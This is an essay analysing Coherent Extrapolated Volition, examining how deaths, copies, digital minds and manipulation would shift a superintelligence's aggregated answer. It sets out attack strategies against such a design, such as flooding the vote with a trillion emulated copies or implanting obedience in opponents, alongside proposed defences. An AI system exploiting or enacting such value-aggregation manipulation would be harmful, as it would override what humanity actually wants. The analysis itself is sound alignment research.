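A thousand people in eight billion can decide a question that few others care about, even though they can hardly affect one that everyone cares about. Suppose 1,000 islanders strongly oppose the dismantling of their reef, at −1 each, 5,000 builders elsewhere mildly want the stone, at +0.1 each, and everyone else is indifferent. The total is 500 − 1,000 = −500, so the reef is kept. After a disaster that randomly leaves one person in a thousand alive, about five builders remain, with a combined weight of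 +0.5. A single surviving islander would outweigh them, but the chance that no islander survives is more than a third. Random deaths may therefore leave humanity's big collective decisions unchanged and still lead to the loss of many things that only a few people loved.

### Why real disasters are not random samples

People who live near each other tend to think alike and to die together. Suppose everyone in a town agrees, each town survives or dies as a whole, and 100 towns of 10,000 people survive. Those million survivors count as only 100 independent people in the formula, so the standard deviation for the 10% group goes back up to 3 percentage points. Real towns are less uniform than this, but a million survivors from a few places are still a less reliable sample of humanity than a million people picked at random.

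Many disasters also kill some kinds of people more than others. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, and famine usually kills the poor first. A nuclear war between northern powers would probably leave a much larger share of humanity in the southern hemisphere, so that hemisphere's religions and politics would count for more. These differences in death rates affect the answer only if the groups that lose more people have different extrapolated wishes from the rest. The formula doesn't cover that case, because a larger sample doesn't correct for who is missing from it. If eight million people survived and nearly all came from one country, they would give a very precise estimate of that country's wishes, but it could be far from what humanity as a whole would have wanted before the disaster.

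Ordinary death is selective too. If the builders wait thirty years, most of today's old people will be dead, and the machine will read the minds of people who grew up in different conditions.

Polling companies correct lopsided samples by giving extra weight to the kinds of people they missed. After the flood, the machine could similarly count each of the five surviving opponents twice, which would make the total 6 − 10 = −4, as before. This requires good records of who died and what they were like, and it assumes that the surviving opponents resemble the drowned ones. It would not work if all ten opponents had drowned, because there would be no opponents left to count. It also gives the dead a vote, which the standard proposal leaves for the survivors to decide. The survivors' total is now +1, so the supporters would be helping to decide whether to restore the votes that used to defeat them.

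### What the survivors can preserve

The survivors may care about what the dead wanted. People carry out wills and keep promises to dead parents, sometimes at considerable cost to themselves. If each of the 95 people left after the flood opposed the proposal by an extra 0.02 out of respect for the drowned, the total would be

1 − 95 × 0.02 = −0.9

and the proposal would fail again. A very small amount of concern is enough when it is widespread. Extrapolation might even strengthen it, since the survivors would learn whatever the machine could find out about the wishes of the dead.

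But the dead would receive this kind of respect only if the survivors chose to give it. Moret illustrates this weakness in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* with a fictional "CEO-CEV", which extrapolates only the chief executive of the company that builds the machine. Everyone else's interests count only as far as the executive would care about them after long thought in ideal conditions. The executive might turn out to care about everyone equally, but Moret argues that nobody would accept CEO-CEV on that chance if ordinary CEV were available. He expects excluded humans to fare better than excluded animals, because people care more about those who resemble them. The dead would presumably benefit from this too, though the survivors of a civil war may feel very little respect for the people they defeated.

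Facts and arguments are easier to recover than votes. Suppose one of the drowned was the only person who had noticed that the proposal would kill the river's fish. In the ideal version of CEV, the machine already has this fact or can discover it, and the "knew more" condition supplies it to everyone's extrapolated self. Likewise, if a philosopher dies with an unpublished argument, the survivors' extrapolated selves are supposed to consider all the arguments, including that one.

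A disposition, unlike an argument, may die with the person who had it. One of the drowned may have loved the river without being argued into it, and no argument could pass that love on. The survivors could learn everything about it, including how it felt, and still not share it. Yudkowsky wrote that the billions now alive "carry the seed complexity" of a far larger future. If the machine has to find that complexity in living minds, anything those minds don't contain may be lost for good, unless somebody would come to value it through reflection.

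It is hard to say how often this would happen, because nobody knows how much of what people would want on reflection depends on common dispositions and how much on rare ones. Yudkowsky thought human psychology contained hundreds of drives, and most survivors presumably have nearly all of them to some degree. Love of places, for example, is common enough that any large group of survivors would include people who have it. A small group is likely to lose drives that are unusually strong or combined in unusual ways, such as a love of one river that outweighs every other consideration. This is roughly what happens in genetics when a population shrinks drastically: common gene variants usually survive and rare ones often disappear.

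### One survivor, and none

If one person is left, the total is that person's number. A random survivor of the hundred has a 60% chance of being a supporter, in which case the proposal passes even though the full population would have rejected it. Coherence no longer has any effect, because one person's wishes can't conflict with anyone else's. The machine can still discount wishes that are muddled or hard to predict, but it can't distinguish firm wishes that most humans share from the survivor's personal quirks.

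The phrase "had grown up farther together" also loses its meaning, because the last survivor has nobody to grow up with. The machine could perhaps model the dead as company for the survivor, but that would take so much information about them that the machine would be close to extrapolating their volition too.

An important difference from CEO-CEV is that the survivor has no other living people to neglect. The survivor could still neglect what the dead wanted for the world, as well as the interests of animals and anyone who comes later. A kind survivor might want the machine to bring humanity back in all its variety. Unless a strong form of convergence holds, the future depends on who happened to survive.

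If no one survives, the sum has no terms and equals zero, so every proposal fails under the toy rule, including one to stop another machine from turning the Earth into paperclips. A real system would probably shut down safely, as Yudkowsky wanted it to do whenever extrapolation proved impossible.

He did describe alternatives that could be computed without any particular living person. If the programmers found the CEV of real people unacceptable, they could extrapolate from "an idealized generic human", perhaps with a push toward altruism, or from an imaginary civilisation of very nice, genetically diverse people. He would allow them about three attempts, since anyone who tried sixteen would be choosing the answer they liked. He intended these alternatives for a humanity that was still alive, but neither requires anyone to be. Deaths could not change the answer, but it would depend on whoever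 wrote the description of the generic human.

Even with no living people left on Earth, the extrapolation base might not be empty, because several hundred people are in cryonic storage today. They are mostly people who had the money and the inclination to have themselves frozen. If the machine could revive them, and its builders had followed Arbital's rule, those few hundred would decide for the whole species.

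## What happens to the answer when people or copies are added

Deaths can take away only the weight that people already have, but there is no limit to how much weight new people can add. Go back to the original hundred people, with sixty weak supporters at +0.1, ten strong opponents at −1 and a total of −4. If every one of them has a child who grows up to agree with them, the total doubles to −8 and the proposal still fails. But if 41 of the supporters have such a child and nobody else does, the total is

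101 × 0.1 + 10 × (−1) = 10.1 − 10 = +0.1

and the proposal passes. Over several generations, a community with large families could change CEV's answer without anyone intending it. As a deliberate attack this would be slow and unreliable, because children often disagree with their parents. A copy of an adult's mind would be ready at once and would start with exactly the same wishes.

### Dr Evil's trillion copies

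Wei Dai's *Hacking the CEV for Fun and Profit* (2010), a very short story on LessWrong, is set in 2045. Dr Evil is racing the Singularity Institute to build a superintelligence, and he is losing. The Institute, which published Yudkowsky's proposal and later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, will run CEV in a week. Dr Evil can scan a brain and make an *emulation*, a program that reproduces how that brain works, but his emulations run too slowly to help him catch up. Then he realises that he may not need to catch up, because CEV gives every human equal weight and an emulated human is surely still human. If he makes a trillion copies of himself, the rest of humanity will have less than 1% of the weight.

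He has storage for only a few hundred emulations, but a trillion identical files compress to little more than the size of one. In case the machine counts identical copies as a single person, he gives each copy a unique experience before adding it to the archive. The copies still share almost all their data, so the compressed archive just fits.

Adding 41 copies of one weak supporter to the hundred people has exactly the same effect as adding the 41 children. Using the average per person, which dealt with the epidemic, doesn't help here, because a total of +0.1 divided by 141 is still above zero. If the machine required an average above 0.05, the attacker would need 181 copies instead of 41. In Dr Evil's case, each of the eight billion other people would have to care roughly 125 times as strongly as each copy to cancel the copies out.

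People might also copy themselves for reasons unrelated to CEV. One commenter imagined a scientist who has never heard of CEV and splits himself into trillions of branches, each testing a different hypothesis, which merge again when one finds the answer. If the machine reads everyone's minds while he is split, it has to decide whether to count him as one person or trillions. A rule that ignores only copies made to influence CEV would exclude Dr Evil's copies but not the scientist's.

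Wei Dai had begun to suspect that something was seriously wrong with preference utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that best satisfies everyone's preferences. He thought CEV had taken two principles from it, that people should get what they want and that they should have equal weight when they want different things. A reader objected that CEV is not itself an ethical theory, though it might produce one. The objection is fair, but the initial dynamic still has to count people before it can produce anything.

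### Whether the copies would get their way

Some readers thought extrapolation would make the plan fail, because a Dr Evil who knew more and thought longer might no longer be evil. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter, argued that even the most twisted person has some sympathy for others, so everyone would keep at least a share of the future. Wei Dai answered that people also want to see their enemies suffer, and a little sympathy may not outweigh that.

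The copies' wishes might also conflict. If each of the trillion copies wants to rule the universe personally, every copy opposes all the others, and the ordinary people's shared wishes might prevail. But if Dr Evil wants the universe to follow his plan and doesn't mind which copy is in charge, the copies' wishes add up. Copying therefore works best for someone who cares about what the world is like rather than who rules it, and this may describe an idealist better than a tyrant.

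Scott Alexander proposed that the machine commit itself to deleting the copies of anyone who had made a trillion of them, so that nobody who understood its code would try. Wei Dai asked whose wishes would lead the machine to delete them. If the copies have 99% of the weight, the machine is already acting mostly for them. Alexander conceded the point, saying that such a machine might stop the next person from trying the trick but would not punish Dr Evil.

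The condition "had grown up farther together" makes the problem worse. If the machine models everyone growing up in one society, the other eight billion people will spend their simulated years surrounded by a trillion Dr Evils. Giving the copies less weight in the final sum would not undo their influence on everyone else's wishes, so the builders would also have to limit the copies' presence in the simulated society.

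### One share for each original person

The simplest remedy is to give each original person one share and divide it among that person and their copies. This works on the day the copies are made. The weak supporter and the 41 copies would each get 1/42 of a share, so together they would add +0.1, and the total would stay at −4.

Fifty years later, the 42 people may have different careers, families and religions. They would be about as distinct as siblings, yet each would still have 1/42 of the influence of a neighbour who had never been copied. This would be hard to justify, particularly if none of them had asked to exist.

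An attacker could also use the rule against his opponents. Suppose he steals a scan of one strong opponent's brain, makes 41 copies and edits them to support the proposal at +1. The 42 minds now average (41 − 1)/42 = +0.95, whereas the opponent alone counted as −1. If he does this to three of the ten opponents, the total rises from −4 to about +1.9. The builders could reserve the whole share for the original, but if the scan destroyed the brain, they would have to work out which copy had the best claim to that share.

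Ordinary children count in full under this rule, because a child's mind is not a copy of either parent's. The rule therefore doesn't protect against 41 agreeing children, or against new minds that somebody builds from scratch to agree with him. "Original" has to refer to minds rather than bodies, because a rule based on physical origin would give identical twins, who come from a single embryo, half a share each. The embryo splits long before it has any thoughts or memories, so neither twin's mind is a copy of the other's.

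### Weighting minds by how much they differ

Another remedy is to give each mind less weight the more it resembles others. Nobody in the discussion gave a formula, but a simple one gives each mind a weight of 1 divided by the sum of its similarities to every mind, including itself. Similarity runs from 0 for minds with nothing in common to 1 for identical ones. If 42 minds are identical and resemble nobody else, each weighs 1/42 and together they count as one person. If they diverge until each pair has a similarity of 0.5, the sum for each is 1 + 41 × 0.5 = 21.5, and together they count as 42/21.5, or about two people. It seems right that copies gain weight as they become separate people.

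Ordinary people resemble each other too. If fifty villagers have a similarity of 0.1 to one another and ten hermits resemble nobody, the villagers count as 50/(1 + 49 × 0.1), or about 8.5 people, and the hermits count as ten. One commenter warned that a measure like this would give insane people a lot of weight and homogeneous cultures very little. Another compared it to an election with one vote per party, in which fringe groups would have nearly as much influence as the Democrats. Twins who grew up together would count for slightly less than two strangers, and newborns, who have had little time to become different from each other, might hardly count at all.

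The result depends on which differences the measure includes. If it counts every difference in memory, Dr Evil can make his copies count separately by filling them with random trivia. If it counts only differences in what people want, it gives less weight to people who agree, even though CEV is meant to find agreement. One suggestion in the discussion was to count each additional copy of a goal for a tenth as much as the one before, so that all of Dr Evil's copies together could never have more than 10/9 of his original weight. But if this rule applied to everyone who shares a goal, a hundred people who all wanted clean water would count as 1.11 people.

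Counting hours of unique experience is a more promising version. Someone who has lived 300,000 hours, or about 34 years, counts as one person, and a copy with one new hour counts as 1/300,000 of a person. The commenter who suggested this thought that ten trillion such copies would still overwhelm everyone else, but they would count as only about 33 million people. Matching eight billion people would take about 2,400 trillion copies. A copy that had lived apart for 34 years would count in full, as would each of two 34-year-old twins, since they have lived every hour separately. A problem with the measure is that a ten-year-old would count for less than a third of a 34-year-old. It also favours fast computers, since an emulation running at a thousand times human speed could count as a full person in under a fortnight.

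### Leaving out the newcomers

The machine could exclude minds that came into existence after a certain date, which would remove all of Dr Evil's copies without having to compare minds. Blueberry, a commenter, suggested starting with biological adults born before, say, 2005, and letting their extrapolated wishes decide whom to add. Starting with a small group has the same advantage here as it did with the mammals, because ten trillion copies would never vote to remove themselves if they were included from the start.

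A cutoff date doesn't affect twins born before it, but it excludes any copy made later, even one that has become a different person over fifty years. It also excludes every child born after the date, until the people already included decide to add them. The choice of date favours some groups over others. Another reader asked why, if the builders use the population of 2000 to be fair, the groups that grew fastest between 1900 and 2000 should keep their gains.

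Blueberry also wanted to leave out anyone conceived by IVF, as a precaution against manufactured people. Nancy Lebovitz objected that these people don't differ noticeably from others, and that building the distinction into something so important would encourage prejudice. The precaution would also achieve very little, since IVF doesn't copy people.

JGWeissman, another commenter, proposed a two-stage CEV. The machine would first extrapolate a small, hand-picked group of moral philosophers to decide how copies should count, and then apply their rules to everyone. A critic suggested a third stage to pick the philosophers. JGWeissman replied that the philosophers would judge only what was fair, not what the machine should do. Another reader said that the machine could then ask everyone about fairness, since honest copies of Dr Evil would admit that they didn't care about it. Nesov imagined one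 of the copies sincerely answering that it was perfectly fair for Dr Evil to rule the universe. Someone has to choose the philosophers, but that is a smaller job than choosing the values of a superintelligence.

### What voting theory adds

In *How Hard Is It to Control an Election?*, Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1987) studied how much computation the person running an election needs to get the winner they want, for instance by adding or removing voters. The difficulty depends on the voting method. Under plurality voting, where the option with the most first choices wins, it is easy to work out which voters to add or remove. Under Condorcet voting, where the winner must beat every other option head to head, the problem is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large election.

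The simple sum doesn't have this kind of protection. An attacker with a list of potential people would add those with the highest numbers. He would have to predict each person's extrapolated wishes, which might be very difficult. He could avoid this by copying himself, because extrapolation will affect his fresh copies' wishes in the same way as his own.

A different line of work deals with a single person voting under many names. Conitzer, in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, looked for rules under which nobody ever benefits from casting extra votes, even if those votes differ from each other, or from not voting at all. He also required the rules to treat all options alike. He proved that only one kind of rule satisfies these conditions:

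- With some fixed probability, which may be zero, the rule picks an option completely at random.
- Otherwise, it draws two options at random. If there is at least one vote and every vote prefers the same one of the two, that option wins. If not, a fair coin decides between them.

With only two options, such as passing or rejecting a proposal, one dissenter among a trillion voters is therefore enough to leave the result to a coin toss. Dr Evil gains nothing from his copies, because his own vote already forces the coin toss. But the rule ignores nearly everything CEV is supposed to determine, such as how many people want something and how much they want it.

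CEV favours leaving things as they are, so it could act only when somebody supports a proposal and nobody opposes it. Adding copies of people wouldn't change the result under this rule either, but a single person who wanted humanity to become paperclips could stop the machine from preventing it. Murdering a proposal's only opponent would also change the answer.

The outlook is better if extra votes cost something. Wagman and Conitzer (2008), in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, pointed out that the earlier results assume they are free. With two options and a cost for each additional vote, the best rule's chance of choosing the majority's option approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. But Dr Evil could still exploit this rule if others helped pay for his extra votes. The best rule that also withstands groups who share the cost does much worse, with what they call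 a relatively low probability of choosing the majority's option in large electorates.

Dr Evil's trick depended on compression, which let him store each extra copy in almost no space. A commenter on *what value extra copies*, a forum poll, suggested valuing a set of copies by how far it can be compressed. Under that rule his archive would count as a few hundred people at most, because his storage can hold only that many distinct people, and he would need more storage to gain more weight. But the rule would also discount real people who are very alike, as the similarity formula does.

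CEV differs from an ordinary election mainly in that the machine reads minds. Someone can vote under many names in an election because officials can't tell that the votes come from one person. A machine that could read Dr Evil's archive would see that the trillion minds shared almost all their memories, and it could probably find the plan to influence CEV among them. A copy also couldn't fake a wish. CEV therefore doesn't need Conitzer's drastic rule to detect duplicates. But knowing that two minds are copies doesn't settle how many votes they should have. According to *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies*, a forum post, many people feel that an extra identical copy adds little value and that destroying one matters little while another survives. This conflicts with the utilitarian practice of valuing each individual separately and adding up the values. If that feeling is right,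 the machine can merge identical copies, but it would still need a rule for copies that have diverged.

### Digital minds that copy nobody

Someone who can build minds could add new ones instead of copying people. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021) considers digital minds with stronger claims to resources and influence than any human has. Their claims might be stronger because there are so many of them, if people can mass-produce minds that each need very little. A single mind might also have a stronger claim because it benefits far more than a person could from the same resources, or because it matters more morally. Shulman and Bostrom think that ignoring these minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that respecting them naively could be disastrous for humanity.

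CEV's simple sum is naive in this way. One new mind that supports the proposal at +5 changes the total from −4 to +1, and a test for duplicates would not catch it. The machine could cap each mind's number at 1, but the builder could then make five such minds with different personalities and life histories. Excluding new minds would prevent this, but it would also leave out beings whose suffering might be real.

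### Animals and minds that do not exist yet

Moret thinks it is unjustified to compute CEV only from humans. His alternative, Sentientist Coherent Extrapolated Volition, directly takes into account the interests of all sentient beings, meaning those that can have experiences such as pain. He objects to ordinary CEV for the same reason he objects to CEO-CEV, which is that the interests of those left out count only as far as those included care about them. He doubts that people would care enough about animals, because factory farming causes enormous suffering for a small gain in taste. The machine might also create suffering minds, either as parts of its own software or inside detailed simulations, possibly on an astronomical scale. Moret allows that other considerations could outweigh these reasons in practice.

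Giving every sentient being an equal vote would let the most numerous species outvote the rest, which is the same problem as Dr Evil's attack, but unintentional. Farmed chickens outnumber people by more than two to one, and if insects are sentient, they would have roughly a billion votes for each human one. We also don't know what a chicken would want if it knew more and thought longer, because a chicken changed enough to understand the question would hardly still be a chicken. Animals' interests could be taken into account without extrapolating their wishes, but then somebody would have to decide what those interests are and how much they count.

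Counting minds that don't exist yet is circular, because which of them will exist depends on what the machine does. Suppose each of two rival plans would create a trillion minds that love the plan that created them. If the machine counts the minds that each plan would create, both plans have overwhelming support. It could avoid this by counting new minds only once they exist, but then anyone able to create minds could gain influence by making more of them, as Dr Evil did.

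Arbital favors keeping the extrapolation base narrow, because extrapolated humans can choose to protect everyone else. If animals ought to have a say, people who had thought about it long enough would presumably give them one. An animal lover might object to having to use influence to secure protection that should be automatic, but Arbital replies that other people may disagree, and that the programmers have no particular reason to side with the animal lover.

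How well this works depends on how strongly everyone else objects to the protection. Suppose ten people want animals protected, at +1 each, and the other ninety mildly object, at −0.05 each. The total is 10 − 4.5 = +5.5, so the animals are protected. If the ninety object at −0.2 each, the total is 10 − 18 = −8, and the animals are not protected. A superintelligence could probably make meat without animals, which would remove the main reason to object. Digital minds may be harder to protect, because owning them could remain useful or enjoyable. Yudkowsky worries that most people might allow the torture of created minds, and Arbital adds that they might want this enough to outweigh a strongly opposed minority. Under a narrow base, the victims would have no vote unless the people who wanted to own them agreed to give them one.

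## What extrapolation can and cannot undo in a manipulated mind

A manipulator can change CEV's answer without adding or removing anybody. Take the original hundred people again, whose total was −4. If somebody turns four of the ten strong opponents into weak supporters, the total becomes

64 × 0.1 + 6 × (−1) = 6.4 − 6 = +0.4

and the proposal passes. Turning three is not enough, because 6.3 − 7 = −0.7. Killing four would not be enough either, since 6 − 6 is exactly zero. A convert changes the total slightly more than a death does, because the convert also joins the other side.

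A manipulator can change only people's present minds, so the four conversions affect the outcome only if they survive extrapolation. Whether they survive depends mostly on which part of the mind the manipulator changed.

### Five ways to change one opponent

Ruth, one of the ten, has lived beside the river all her life. She loves it and wants to be someone who looks after it. The company behind the proposal wants her to stop objecting.

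The simplest thing the company can do is lie. It tells Ruth that the fish are already dead and that the proposal will bring them back, and she changes sides. The machine has data showing that the fish are alive, so it supplies that fact and she objects again at −1. "Knew more" is enough to undo the lie, as it was with Fred and the diamond. This works even if Ruth would never have believed the truth from a stranger, because in the ideal version the machine puts the knowledge straight into its model of her mind. A lie she has believed for years is harder to undo. If Ruth has spent a decade blaming her neighbours for killing the fish, she may still resent them after learning that they didn't.

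The company could instead train Ruth to dismiss any evidence from its critics. "Thought faster" does little about this on its own, since someone who reasons badly would just reach the same wrong answer sooner. Self-knowledge is more useful. Arbital gives the example of someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes this comes from the goodness of their heart. A printout of their emotions then shows how much bitterness they feel towards people who wear green shoes, and they change their mind. Ruth could likewise review every time she dismissed a critic who turned out to be right. If she still thinks that beliefs should fit the evidence, she will probably drop the habit.

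Next, suppose the company secretly gives Ruth a drug that dulls her love of the river. She believes nothing false about the river and reasons well, so "knew more" and "thought faster" would correct little. But she still wants to be someone who cares about the river, and "were more the people we wished we were" gives that wish priority over her present indifference. This is harder than Fred's case, where the machine only had to remove a hatred he disowned, because restoring a feeling Ruth has lost requires information about what that feeling was like.

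The company does better if it leaves Ruth's love of the river alone and implants a wish to obey its chairman. She still objects to the proposal, but she is ashamed of objecting and hopes to grow out of it. The clause that would have protected her from the drug now helps the company, because the more she becomes the person she wishes to be, the less she opposes the chairman. Under the "knew more" condition, she learns about the implant, but she may not mind it and may even be grateful.

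The rest of Ruth's mind might still lead her extrapolated self to give up the implanted wish. If she also values honesty, and obeying the chairman would mean lying to her sister, her extrapolated self would have to think about that conflict. The wish may also rest on a false belief, for example that the chairman is unusually wise. It might then fade once she knew what the chairman was really like, although in Yudkowsky's example, Fred's hope of becoming a being without hatred grows stronger over the years, even after he realises that the myth behind it is false.

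Finally, the company could change how Ruth judges arguments, so that an argument seems sound to her exactly when the chairman endorses it. Even if the machine gives her every fact, she will draw only the conclusions he would approve of, and with more time she will draw more of them. She will use the same standard to decide what kind of person to be. CEV has people consider all the arguments and assess their validity, which requires a test of validity. If the machine uses Ruth's test, her extrapolated volition will follow the chairman's views, but if the designers substitute their own test, they will have decided part of the answer for everyone.

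Two things could still help Ruth. First, people react to what they see as well as to arguments. Yudkowsky answered those who feared that other humans were "rotten bastards" by saying that extrapolation works through the part of you that looks at a bad outcome and recoils. A detailed view of the dead river might upset Ruth before she had thought about the chairman at all, unless the company had altered that reaction too. Second, extrapolation assumes that people "had grown up farther together", so Ruth's extrapolated self spends years among people who don't defer to the chairman and can argue with her. Growing up together helps if she is the only one with the implant, but it would make things worse if ninety of the hundred had it.

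### Why a wiser Ruth cannot choose the direction

The machine can't ask a wise Ruth, free of the implant, which of her present wishes to keep. Yudkowsky explained why when a reader asked whether a rare individual's vision might be a better goal than the collective one. The machine has to learn what counts as wiser from somebody's judgement of wisdom, and at the start the only judgement available is the one people have now. He illustrated the problem with a made-up word, "flongy". You can't ask which definition of "flongy" you would choose if you were flongier, because you would need the definition before you could begin.

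You can, however, ask which definition of wisdom you would choose if you knew more and thought faster. The machine can then make you wiser by that definition, ask the resulting self for a better one, and repeat until the answers stop changing. Extrapolation has to start from who you are now, and the final self "cannot reach down like a skyhook" to lift you. If the company has altered the first step, every later step builds on that alteration.

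A small model shows why it matters which part of the mind the company alters. Let *c* be how much Ruth cares about the river, from 0 to 1, and let *i* be how much she thinks she ought to care. She contributes −*c* to the sum. In each round of extrapolation, *c* moves halfway towards *i*. Before anyone interferes, *c* and *i* are both 1.

The drug lowers *c* to 0.2 but leaves *i* at 1. Over three rounds *c* rises to 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9, and it keeps rising until Ruth's contribution to the total is back at −1. The implanted wish leaves *c* at 1 but lowers *i* to 0.2, so *c* falls to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 on its way to 0.2. Ruth ends up barely objecting, although on the day of the reading she loved the river as much as ever. If the company implants the wish in six of the ten opponents, the total is 6 − 4 − 6 × 0.2 = +0.8 and the proposal passes.

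Ruth can recover if her more basic standards are intact. Let *k* be how much she would think she ought to care if she judged by her most basic standards, and let *i* move halfway towards *k* in each round while *c* follows *i*. If the implant has lowered only *i*, then *c* dips to 0.6, stays there for a round, and climbs back towards 1. If the company has lowered *k* as well, both *i* and *c* end at 0.2. Adding a fourth level wouldn't change this pattern, because every level eventually follows the one that nothing else corrects. In a real mind, values aren't limited to this fixed order and can check each other in any direction, which is why Ruth's honesty might expose the wish to obey.

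Extrapolation gives less weight to wishes that are further from a person's current ones. If Ruth needs many rounds to get back to the view she held last month, she may therefore have less influence than she did then, even though she recovers.

A manipulation that fails to convert anyone can also work. Suppose Ruth's old wishes and the implanted ones conflict so badly that the machine can't determine what she wants. If the muddle is bad enough for her to count as 0, the company needs to do this to only five opponents, and the total is 6 − 5 = +1, the same as after the flood drowned five of them. However, Yudkowsky wanted muddle to weaken a "yes" faster than a "no", so the company might have to confuse more than five.

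The order of the questions matters too. The machine asks whether Ruth wants a given desire included before it asks what she wants from an AI, but Yudkowsky did not specify how much she should already know when she answers. If asked on the first day, an obedient Ruth might tell the machine to leave out her love of the river, but if it showed her the chairman's lies first, she might tell it to leave out her obedience instead. Yudkowsky was willing to let the machine try a second order of evaluation if the first gave no coherent result. That would not protect Ruth, because both orders could give coherent results, including the one that reflects what the chairman wants.

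### Whether it matters how a desire got there

Philosophers have argued for decades about whether a desire's origin affects whether it is really yours. Harry Frankfurt held that it depends on how your desires fit together now. In one of his examples, a drug addict could not resist the drug but is glad to want it, and this makes the craving his own in a way that it is not for an addict who hates his craving. Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, quotes Frankfurt as saying that if someone stands wholeheartedly behind a desire, "it really does not matter how he got that way". Frankfurt added that the desire must be reasonably well integrated with the rest of the person's mind.

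Frankfurt was writing about free action and moral responsibility, but his view is easy to turn into a rule for CEV. The machine would read Ruth's present mind and keep whatever she endorses. It would undo the drug's effect, because she doesn't endorse her indifference, and it would keep the obedience, because she does endorse that. His extra condition protects her from clumsy manipulation, since a wish to obey implanted last night may fit badly with everything else she cares about. It wouldn't protect her from a company that also adjusted the rest of her mind to match.

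The usual objection, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), is that manipulation can taint people's judgements about their desires as easily as the desires themselves. If each judgement needs a higher one to validate it, the regress never ends. Colburn's *Autonomy and adaptive preferences* (2011) recounts a case from Marilyn Friedman that is very close to Ruth's. A woman's upbringing has taught her to want to obey her husband to an oppressive degree. She strongly prefers not to wash the dishes, but just as strongly wishes she had no such disobedient preferences. Friedman doubts that the woman would be governing herself if she overrode her reluctance, and most people probably share that intuition.

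This is awkward for CEV, because Fred and this woman both have a desire that conflicts with a higher-order wish to be rid of it. Always favouring the higher-order wish would save Steve's life but keep the woman washing dishes, while always favouring the basic desire would free her but have Fred commit murder. Something other than the level of the wish must explain the difference between the two cases, perhaps how each person came to have it.

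Mele defends the view that history matters. In his favourite kind of case, an exceptionally nice woman who worked hard to become that way goes to sleep, and manipulators give her the values of a ruthless killer without her consent. The next morning she acts on them. Many readers feel that she isn't responsible for what she does, although a killer with the same values would be. Mele turns this into a set of conditions that together remove responsibility. In Ruth's case they would run roughly as follows:

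- For years, her values ruled out even a desire to back the proposal.
- She was responsible for having those values.
- Recent manipulation, to which she did not consent, suddenly and radically changed them so that backing the proposal appeals to her.
- As a result, she cannot bring herself to refuse, or she could refuse only because of other values that the manipulators gave her.

A CEV that used this test would set aside what the manipulators had put in and work from Ruth's earlier values, if it could find out what they were, perhaps from an earlier record of her mind. But the test covers only sudden and radical changes. If the company changed her values a little each month for ten years, her case would not meet Mele's conditions. He offers them as enough to remove responsibility, not as a complete account of manipulation, so he isn't committed to saying that gradual changes like these are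 harmless. Still, a CEV that relied on his conditions would not correct for slow manipulation, which would give the company a reason to change her slowly.

*History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele 1993) quotes and examines John Christman's version of the historical view, which has no such time limit. On Christman's view, a desire is autonomous if you did not resist its development when you paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if you had. The lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and the reflection must be minimally rational and free of self-deception. Ruth would have fought the implant if she had noticed it, so her wish to obey fails the test. It would also fail if the company had sedated her into accepting the implant. The test could still miss a gradual change in which Ruth, slightly altered each month, sees nothing wrong with the next small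 step.

Talbert (2009), in *Implanted Desires, Self-Formation and Blame*, argues that history does not matter in this way, at least for blame. He discusses another of Mele's characters, Beth, whom manipulators have turned into a psychological duplicate of the murderer Charles Manson. If Beth now maliciously injures you, she acts from real ill will, and Talbert thinks your anger at her is reasonable however she came to be like that. He may be right about blame, but a machine that computes a future for humanity has a different task. It could classify Beth as dangerous and blameworthy and still attribute her manipulated wishes to the manipulators.

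There is also a good argument for counting Beth's considered wishes. She will have to live in the future that the machine brings about, whereas the earlier Beth is gone. Dismissing someone's considered wishes because of where they came from is also insulting, and it would be easy to abuse. A government could use the same reasoning to ignore religious converts or people who changed their politics at university. Mele's own examples suggest that the rule should be narrow. Phil believes for philosophical reasons that nobody deserves praise or blame, until a surgeon secretly gives him the opposite belief one night. The next day he helps build a house for charity, as he often does, and Mele thinks it would be hard to convince most readers that Phil deserves no credit. An implanted belief by itself seems to bother people much less than the reversal of someone's character.

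### Wishes that shrink to fit

Some desires change without a manipulator. In the fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Jon Elster called this an *adaptive preference*, one that changes because the person believes something is unavailable. He contrasted it with *character planning*, where you knowingly train yourself to want things you can have. Suppose the company fences off the river. Ruth might decide that the water was always dirty, or she might admit that she misses the river and deliberately take up gardening.

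Elster thought that adaptive preferences undermine autonomy and that character planning does not, but Colburn argues that he never drew a satisfactory line between them. Being unconscious can't be enough to make a process undermine autonomy, since hunger and tiredness usually arise unconsciously and nobody thinks that eating or sleeping is a failure of autonomy. Colburn instead appeals to *covert influence*, where a preference has an explanation that the person is necessarily unaware of. The fox could hardly go on calling the grapes sour if he admitted to himself that he was doing it because he couldn't reach them.

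CEV should be quite good at undoing adapted preferences. If Ruth knew more, she could learn both that the water was clean and why she decided that it wasn't. A superintelligence might also be able to take the fence down, leaving her nothing to adapt to. Where people want little because they have always had little, extrapolation could reveal much bigger wishes than any survey would find. It might fail if the adaptation is deep enough. After thirty years behind the fence, Ruth may have no trace of the old pleasure left, and then learning that she once had it would not make her want it again.

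Colburn's idea also suggests that the machine could test people's desires by explaining where each one came from and keeping those they still have afterwards. This would catch rationalisations and any implant that Ruth would resent, but not the obedience, because she would be glad to have it.

### Nobody chooses their first values

Children are a problem for all these tests. Ruth's parents took her to the river before she could talk and praised her when she picked up litter. She never agreed to this, and at three she had no earlier values that could have led her to resist it. If her love of the river is still her own, then the obedience of a child whose parents teach obedience to the chairman seems to be just as much the child's own.

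Mele's conditions don't cover this child, because they require the person to have been responsible for an earlier system of values. Christman's test barely applies either, since it is unclear what a toddler would have resisted after minimally rational reflection. In a case that Talbert takes from Susan Wolf, a vicious dictator brings up his son JoJo, who as a result can't recognise that what he does is wrong. A machine couldn't recover an earlier, decent JoJo, because there never was one. It could extrapolate only the JoJo his father shaped or an invented JoJo with different parents.

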